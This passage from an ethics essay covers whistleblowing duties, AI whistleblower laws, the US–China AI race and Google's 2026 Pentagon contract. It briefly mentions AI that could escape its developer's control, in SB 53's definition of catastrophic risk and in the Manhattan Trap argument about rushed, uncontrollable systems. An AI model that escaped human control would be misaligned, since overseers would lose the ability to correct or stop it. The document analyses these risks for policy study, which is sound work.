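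Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering ethics, thought that De George had misunderstood why whistleblowers speak. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his observation that they are usually deeply involved in what they reveal. Davis concluded that their duty comes from their own part in the wrong, and not from their power to prevent harm. In his account an employee must reveal what she knows if

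- she learned it through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily,
- she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and
- she believes, again correctly and with good reason, that her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks.

Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. Boisjoly then gave a presidential commission documents showing what his company had known. He could no longer save the astronauts, yet most people would call him a whistleblower. Davis thought De George's conditions could not explain this, because they require a future harm and a good chance of preventing it. On the complicity view, Boisjoly had to speak because his company was giving a false account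 of work he had taken part in.

A defender of De George can reply that other astronauts were going to fly in shuttles of the same design, so there was still harm to prevent. That is a fair answer for *Challenger*, but not for a cover-up that endangers nobody new. Davis's theory has the opposite difficulty. An outsider who happens to find proof of a deadly fault has no part in it, so the theory gives her no duty to report it, though most people would think she has one.

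### An engineer and a hidden test result

Suppose the engineer in California now works on software that picks out enemy vehicles in drone video for a government project. The contract allows the software to mistake at most 5 civilian vehicles for military ones in a test of 1,000 scenes. She helps to run the test and it mistakes 60. Her manager relabels the run as practice, and the project tells the Pentagon that the software passed. Troops will receive it in six weeks. (The case is invented.)

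De George would have her go first to her manager and then to the people above him. If they do nothing, she may go outside the company. With only six weeks left, she could reasonably skip any level that cannot stop the delivery. The test log gives her convincing evidence, so whether she has a duty depends mostly on the fifth condition. An official who can delay the delivery would probably act on the log. A newspaper story might achieve less, since Hegseth has already said publicly that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. But that policy does not excuse her manager, because officials cannot weigh a risk that is hidden from them.

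Under Davis's conditions, she has a duty straight away. She joined the company by choice, she learned of the failure through her job, and her own test is now part of a false report. She has to correct the report even if she expects to be ignored. A colleague in the payroll office who came across the same log would have no such duty, though De George might say he has one.

Davis explains the engineer's own case better, because she would feel implicated even if the software were never used. But his argument does not require her to go public, because he allowed a whistleblower to tell a suitable representative of the public instead. The false report was made to the Pentagon, so she can end her part in the deception by telling someone there who is independent of the project.

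### Consequences the discloser cannot see

If the test is classified, she also has to consider what the disclosure might do, and she can see only part of that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software would wrongly kill 50 people and a newspaper story has a 40% chance of stopping it. Publishing then saves 20 lives on average. But an enemy also learns from the story which vehicles the software misreads. If there is a 2% chance that the enemy uses this to disguise its own vehicles and kills 2,000 people, publishing causes 40 deaths on average, compared with 10 if the chance is 0.5%.

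The decision depends on whether that probability is above or below 1%, and she can't tell which, because she doesn't know what the enemy has already found out or where the army plans to use the software. A confidential report to an investigator with a security clearance might have only a 25% chance of stopping the delivery, which saves 12.5 lives on average, but it reveals nothing to the enemy.

The officials who keep the secret are not impartial judges of these risks either. Groves reclassified Szilard's petition even though it contained no technical information to protect. An insider's ignorance is therefore a good reason to be careful and to try a confidential route first, but it cannot justify permanent silence about any wrong that an official chooses to classify.

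Delmas (2015) reaches a similar position on people who leak government secrets. She calls such leaks political vigilantism and thinks they are wrong on the face of it, because the leaker takes a decision that belongs to public institutions. A leak can still be justified if the public ought to know and debate the information and the leaker takes care to limit the damage. Vanunu has a fair claim to have met the first requirement, but a weaker one on the second.

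### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law had offered him little protection.

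In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement terms, set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

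Fear of retaliation persisted after the exit terms were dropped. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, and those colleagues may decide to keep quiet as a result.

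### Whom the new laws protect

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive, which since August 2026 has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The US Congress has a bill but has not passed it.

| Rules | Who may report, and what | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Any employee of a developer of the most powerful models may report a breach of the act. Staff responsible for critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk. | Contractors, outside testers, and anyone who goes to the press |
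| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants may report a breach of the AI Act. | Dangers that break no EU rule, and AI made only for military or national security use |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors may report a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. | Staff of outside testing organisations, breaches of state law, and anyone who goes to the press |

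SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, while New York protects people who report a danger to even one person. It is also unclear which employees count as "responsible" for safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow coverage to late amendments.

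The law is more useful to an employee who catches her company breaking its own published safety rules, because any employee may report such a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million, so a lawsuit by the employee would be a stronger deterrent.

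The EU goes further in allowing disclosure to the public. The directive protects someone who goes to the press after official channels have failed, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office also opened a confidential channel through which people can report breaches of the AI Act directly. (Sofia Liguori's decision to speak to the press comes up in the later section on Google.)

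The American bill would suit the engineer better than SB 53 does. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) sets no minimum number of deaths, and lets people report to regulators, the attorney general or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could take those rights away. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps in it. An employer could defend itself by showing that it had responded to the danger, however feebly. The bill does not mention unvested shares, which can be worth more than a salary. It also does not protect foreign staff whose visas depend on their jobs, or anyone who refuses an unlawful order (see the section on court cases).

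Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, but by June 2026 it had not moved since going to committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of mid-October, only the House and a Senate committee had passed versions of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 17 November, Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) was still urging Congress to finish it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has its own section on AI whistleblowers, is a discussion draft. The protections were therefore still only a proposal in late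 2026.

### What changes when the work is classified

None of these AI laws gives much protection to the engineer with the hidden test. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and an officer's approval of each strike may count as human oversight. The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems. The American bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and does not mention classified information, so it would not protect her if secrecy law forbade the disclosure. Even Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to protect some disclosures to the press, would exclude classified material.

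Under the Espionage Act of 1917, an American who gives national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years on each count. Courts have not accepted the defence that the public needed to know. When Ellsberg stood trial for leaking the Pentagon Papers, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had done it. He went free in 1973 only because the judge dismissed the charges over government misconduct. Britain's highest court rejected a public-interest defence in 2002. Canada allows a narrow one, generally for people who have already tried official channels, which shows that a country can keep secrets without ruling out the defence.

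The engineer's best protection comes from older laws about government contracts. It is illegal to lie to the Pentagon about a test to get paid, and federal law protects contractors' staff who report fraud or a substantial danger to public safety. They can report to the department's inspector general, a partly independent internal investigator whose office can receive classified evidence, or to certain members of Congress. Separate rules cover work for the intelligence agencies. The law has a gap when a government official, rather than the engineer's employer, orders the retaliation. In April 2026 Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to take up a bill that would close it, according to Congress.wiki (2026). A House subcommittee has also proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, which Brown, in *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD*, calls the first of its kind.

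These channels may fail because they depend on the government's willingness to investigate itself. If they do, the engineer is close to Vanunu's position, and she may have a moral case for publishing but almost no legal one. Publishing would then require so great a sacrifice that few people could call it a duty, even if Davis is right that she must correct the report. While the official route is open, she should not copy the test log or take it home, because that could be a crime. She can record on an approved system when the test took place and where the log is stored, and give that information to the inspector general.

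## The race with China as a reason to join, 2024–2026

Vanunu and the AI whistleblowers objected to work they were already doing. The argument an American researcher is most likely to hear before starting such work is that China will build the most powerful AI first if people like her stay away. This is the rival-threat justification with China in place of Germany. Between 2024 and 2026, several writers and company leaders strengthened it, and some argued that she has a duty to join.

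### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most fully in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within years. In one of the essays, "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that the first country to have it could do decades of military research in a few years. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition whose weapons were 20 or 30 years ahead lost 292 people while killing at least 20,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even let the leading country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

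He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence would be permanent. Robot soldiers would never mutiny, and AI could examine every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He said he believed in democracy because he did not know which values were right and a democracy can correct its mistakes.

Finally, he argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its systems, whereas one two months ahead would be too frightened to stop. He called hopes of a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it quickly and win.

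This is a strong case for permitting researchers to join. It requires only that the American government be less dangerous with such power than the Chinese Communist Party, and that voters can remove it. In the inequality from Rotblat's case, the harm averted is a permanent tyranny, so even a small chance of a Chinese victory could outweigh large risks. Researchers who stay away for the sake of safety also have to explain why a shorter American lead would be safer.

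The case gained official support in 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first.

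Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended working with democratic governments in 2026, arguing that democratic values should prevail. That year he also called for an American standards body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want democracies to lead and still think everyone is moving too fast. His defence supports working with governments in general, but it does not show that a company should accept a particular contract, such as the one Google signed (covered in the next section).

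### Whether engineers owe their country defence work

Work can be worthwhile without any particular person having a duty to do it, so the claim that a researcher must join needs a further premise. Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska offer one in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley grew out of military contracts and publicly funded research, and that its engineers became rich under the protection of American forces, but that many then worked on photo-sharing and food delivery. Karp and Zamiska think these engineers owe the country help with its defence, and warn that its adversaries will not wait while the engineers debate the ethics.

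Soldiers accept serious risks for people who stay at home, and it is fair to ask what those people do in return. But an engineer can contribute through taxes or civilian research, and owing someone a debt does not oblige her to do wrong for them. An engineer educated in India who arrived last year owes much less than the investors who made fortunes. Palantir also profits when engineers accept the argument, which is a good reason to check the facts with someone else.

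A duty of rescue like Singer's is a better foundation because it does not depend on what a country has given its engineers. It could require a researcher with very rare skills to join, but it gives the engineer in California only a weak reason to join, because she is easily replaced. It also applies only if a catastrophe is likely and her work would make it less likely.

### The same argument in Hangzhou

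An engineer in Hangzhou seems to have at least as much reason to help her government as the Californian has, because her country is behind. Aschenbrenner argues that the first country with superintelligence might be able to disarm every other, and that the United States is ahead and must stay there. The race is also official American policy. The AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. Karp and Zamiska's argument applies to the Hangzhou engineer too, since the Chinese state paid for universities and protected its technology companies.

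Aschenbrenner could reply that helping a one-party state become permanent is much worse than helping a democracy. An engineer in Hangzhou might agree and want no part in her government's project. She might also fear American domination and want China to keep level without winning, as Sakharov wanted for the Soviet Union. Both countries can keep level at once, which is not true of staying ahead, so an American who joins to preserve a lead should expect people like her to respond.

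### How large the American lead is

The United States has a very large lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the computers could use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably there. They put the centre's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

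The national figures are similar to those for the single site. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei's chips to provide roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

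The lead is much smaller in the quality of released models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how long ago the best public closed model had reached the level of the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis measure in October, when the best American model scored 58.

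The two kinds of measure differ because one rates a country's best single model and the other its total computing power. Training that model takes only part of the computing power, and a company that is behind can learn from published research and its rivals' models. Total computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments it can try. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explained early on that near-equal models and a large American advantage in chips could both be real. If superintelligence comes from huge numbers of AI systems doing research, as Aschenbrenner expected, Raschka's 93 days understates the American advantage, because a country with a seventh of the computing power can run only about a seventh as many systems.

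Raschka notes that the 93-day figure also excludes models that companies have not released. These models matter most if AI begins to improve itself inside a laboratory. The figure also rises by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 over the next 29 days.

An average across many tasks can hide how models perform on the most dangerous ones. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), which reports on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap about twice as long as Raschka's. But a model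 that is behind can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open-weight models in Barry's comparison, and in Epoch AI's tests it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Counts of data centres in China exclude the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. These will provide the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity at Horinger. Chip counts also leave out China's rapid construction of power stations, which Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) think could help it close the gap.

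Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and that China might therefore outbuild the United States. So far he has been wrong, because China has the electricity but too few good chips. But the American public lead in models is only three months, much closer to the two months he said would leave no margin for safety than to the two years he wanted.

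### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

A race requires a rival that both wants the technology and can build it. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing to AGI while China's strategy serves long-term development. He and several co-authors have also studied how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race. One of those co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which presents much of their evidence.

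China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get industries to use AI, with the economy and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had not tried to concentrate the country's computing power in one project. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body in the physical world.

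The same article reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

There is evidence on the other side too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have spent a fraction of what American ones have. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI. Beijing also restricts foreign travel by leading AI staff, which suggests it thinks they know something valuable. Published plans are weak evidence in any case, because a government can keep its most important project secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project in 1942.

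A Chinese project on the American scale would be hard to hide, however, because it would need very large data centres or a great deal of computing capacity rented from foreign owners, who could see how it was used and whose governments could cut it off. On the public evidence of late 2026, China wants a powerful AI industry but is not running a crash programme to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

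Aschenbrenner could accept all of this. He wrote in 2024 that American companies had made a much bigger bet on AI than Chinese ones, and he expected China's leaders to pursue AI in earnest once they understood what was at stake. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree about whether China will race regardless of what the United States does, or mainly in response to it.

### The missile gap

American governments have exaggerated a rival's lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a bomb to the United States. American intelligence agencies then tried to predict how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have.

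| Date of the American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The highest forecast was more than 100 times too high. By late 1961 the gap favoured the United States, which had several dozen such missiles.

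The analysts could photograph only a small part of the Soviet Union from spy planes, so they estimated how many missiles its factories could make, and readers mistook this for a forecast of how many they would make. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, consistently gave higher numbers than the Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Soon after he took office, his administration found that the gap did not exist, and satellite photographs confirmed this in 1961.

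Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Today's estimates of China's progress also include guesses about what China could do if it tried, and some of the people who repeat them sell AI to the Pentagon. But the missile gap does not prove that the next warning will be false, since the United States had also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Part of the claim about China can now be checked by satellite, and images of Horinger showed less there than an alarmed observer might have guessed.

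### How racing can create the threat

A mistaken fear of a rival can come true if the rival reacts to it. After learning that the missile gap was imaginary, the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his real inferiority.

Suppose that two countries each spend $20 billion a year on AI for their own purposes, plus 80% of whatever they think the other spends. If both estimates are correct, each spends $100 billion. Country A then starts to overestimate B's spending by a quarter, while B continues to estimate correctly. (The numbers are invented, in billions of dollars a year.)

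| Round | What A thinks B spends | What A spends | What B spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 120 | 116 |
| 2 | 145 | 136 | 129 |
| 3 | 161 | 149 | 139 |
| In the long run | 225 | 200 | 180 |

By the second round, B spends more than the $125 billion that A had wrongly feared. A's analysts will feel vindicated, and B's analysts can point to A's spending as the reason for B's. In the long run, spending nearly doubles on both sides, and A is only slightly ahead.

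The result depends on how strongly B reacts. If B spent $100 billion whatever A did, A's mistake would waste $20 billion a year and the threat would not grow. *Counter considerations on ai arms races* observes that people who favour racing usually claim China would race anyway. If so, American restraint would gain nothing. There is little evidence either way, but China is unlikely to be completely indifferent to what America does. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American plan's language about dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

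A researcher deciding whether to join therefore faces the problem that worried Bohr in 1944. If the American project increases the threat, she has to count that among the harms her work contributes to.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman took this further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). For the sake of argument, they accepted the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally to survive. They argued that if these assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

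- A government that is about to lose permanently has every reason to sabotage or attack its rival first, even at the risk of a major war.
- Governments in a hurry are more likely to build a system that nobody can control, and such a system is as powerful as the argument says.
- If superintelligence can overpower a foreign army, it can also free the leaders who control it from their own courts and voters, so that even a victorious democracy might not remain one.

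Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would prefer mutual restraint if it could rely on the other. For example, each government might value mutual restraint at 10, both racing at 3 and being left behind at 0. If winning alone is worth 12, each should race whatever the other does. If the dangers reduce the value of winning alone to 6, each should hold back if it is more than about 43% sure the other will. The argument therefore depends on whether a country would be better off winning alone than under mutual restraint.

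Aschenbrenner would reply that these dangers come from a close race, and that a large lead removes much of the pressure to cut corners. That is plausible for accidents if the leader uses its lead to slow down, but Hegseth's preference for speed suggests that this government would not. A larger lead also does less to reduce the danger of attack, because a rival becomes more desperate as it falls further behind.

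A more practical objection to an agreement is that neither government could check what the other was doing. Cooling towers show how large a data centre is, but not whether its computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers. Both governments would have to accept inspectors or monitoring built into the chips. This is a serious difficulty, but it is a reason to work on inspection as well as to race.

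Others doubt that superintelligence would be so decisive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks a country could protect its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a rival has less reason to strike first, but the United States also has less reason to race, since coming second would not mean defeat.

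The Manhattan Trap is about what governments should do, and an engineer cannot bring about a treaty by turning down a job. It undermines the claim that she must join, because nobody has a duty to help their country do something that leaves it worse off. It is a weaker argument that joining is wrong, since she might reasonably believe that the race will continue and that the American side needs careful people.

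### Deciding without the intelligence

The engineer in California will not see the secret reports on China, and a recruiter who has seen them cannot show them to her, but she can still estimate how much each piece of public evidence should change her mind. To use invented figures again, suppose she starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that China has a crash programme, and her recruiter says that it does. If he would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, her estimate should rise only to about 34%. He may be honest, but his warning is weak evidence because he would probably give it even if there were no crash programme. If satellites then found several enormous new data centres under military guard, and that would happen 60% of the time with a crash programme and 10% without one, this evidence alone should raise her estimate from 30% to 72%.

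If she joins, she should write down beforehand what would make her leave. The conditions have to be things she could actually observe, such as these:

- Two years from now, China still has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and shows no sign of concentrating it in one project.
- China accepts limits with real inspection, and the United States refuses them.
- The American lead grows, and neither her company nor the government uses any of it to test more carefully.

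She should also write down what would strengthen her reasons to stay, such as a Chinese model that overtakes every American one, or good evidence that China has stolen a leading model's weights. Otherwise her list will only give her excuses to leave. If one of her conditions for leaving is met, she has the same duty to reconsider that Rotblat's colleagues had, though she may find other reasons to stay.

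She can also ask for work that would be useful whether or not China is racing, such as protecting model weights. Aschenbrenner thought theft was one of China's easiest ways to catch up, so better security would help preserve the lead he wanted. It would also give Beijing much less reason for alarm than another giant data centre would.

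## Google's military AI contracts and the staff who resigned, 2018–2026

The race with China is an argument for joining a national AI project, but many of Google's AI staff became part of one without applying. When they joined Google, it had promised to keep its AI out of weapons, but it later withdrew that promise. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon drone contract after its employees protested. In 2026 it agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified military work. Alex Turner, René Mayrhofer and Sofia Liguori resigned in protest. Most of their colleagues stayed, including some who had pledged never to support autonomous weapons. Whether those who stayed are doing wrong depends largely on how complicit they are in the military's use of the model, because the military chooses the targets and thousands of people built the model.

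### From Project Maven to classified networks

Project Maven used AI to sort images of people and objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it in 2018, and about a dozen resigned, according to The Week's *Project Maven*. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, and Google let it expire.

Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, already had a stricter understanding with Google. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of the laboratory's technology.

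Google returned to military work gradually. In 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that DeepMind staff wrote a letter in 2024 asking for a review of military customers and a new governance body, but Google took no decisive action. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away* reported that Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as its reason. By December the Pentagon was using Gemini for its unclassified chatbot.

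Hassabis said afterwards that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms before it accepts a project. But an engineer who joined because Google had listed things it would never do loses that assurance if the company now promises only to consider each case.

### What Google agreed to in April 2026

On 27 April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers published a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

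The news site The Information obtained the terms of Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Reuters summarized them in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify them. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". They also agreed that Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters if the government asks.

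"Should not" expresses a hope rather than the duty that "shall not" would have created. Nobody defined "appropriate", and the Pentagon's own policy already allows autonomous weapons if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The sentence protects only Americans from surveillance. Read literally, the phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence would not rule out mass surveillance under human supervision.

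Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks Google would have to remove any safeguard that prevented the government from doing something lawful. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), he says OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee at least some protection against domestic mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract. An article in Lawfare adds that the Pentagon reportedly made these deals outside the ordinary federal rules on contracts and disputes. If so, whether Google could enforce any limit depends entirely on its contract's wording.

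Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (quoted in Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). It also said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading companies (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Google had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, because its competitors had accepted similar terms and the administration had blacklisted Anthropic for rejecting them.

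Google still turns down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for directing drone swarms by voice. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The reviewers could assess that project because they knew its purpose, but they will not be able to assess a similar task when an officer asks Gemini for help on a classified network.

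### Turner's petition and his counter-offer

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, first focused on Google's contract to sell cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He learned of it in January 2026, after the department's officers had shot and killed two people. He turned his attention to the Pentagon in February, when it gave Anthropic an ultimatum over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

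Turner thought Google would care little if 100 engineers resigned but a great deal if it lost Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition asking him to oppose the deal, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. In March, with Turner's encouragement, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. The campaign may therefore have made the Pentagon hesitate, but it did not prevent the deal.

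Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-offer for Google to put to the government, which he later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Its main terms were these:

- For each use of force, an identifiable person must make an independent judgement. If a system recommends targets faster than anyone can assess them, it fails this test even if somebody approves every one.
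- The government may not use the company's AI to turn bulk data, including data it has bought, into profiles of people it has no particular reason to investigate. This applies to foreigners too, with stricter rules for Americans and people in the United States.
- The company must be able to monitor and suspend any use that involves targeting or profiling. On isolated networks it would supply only models that lack those abilities.
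- A panel of seven senior staff would review contracts. It could not block them, but an annual report would tell AI staff how often the chief executive had overruled it.

The proposal exempted missile defence and logistics. Experts in military and surveillance law praised it, but Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused it. The military is unlikely to choose targets with a system that a supplier can switch off. Turner hoped that Google would then withdraw, and that other companies would find it easier to resist if two had already withdrawn.

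Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. Junior colleagues reviewed it, but Turner never got an answer from the senior staff. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and left on 9 June without a new job.

### The letter and the other resignations

More than 600 employees signed the letter to Pichai, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, and by early May about 1,000 had signed. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, and about a third asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, they wrote that people were already dying through misuse of "the technology we're playing a key role in building". They argued that Google could avoid being associated with such harms only by refusing all classified work. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified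 work was the wrong limit.

The protest was smaller than the one over Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned in 2018, told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened the staff's position. Some employees had not heard of the letter, because Google had never clearly told them about the contract.

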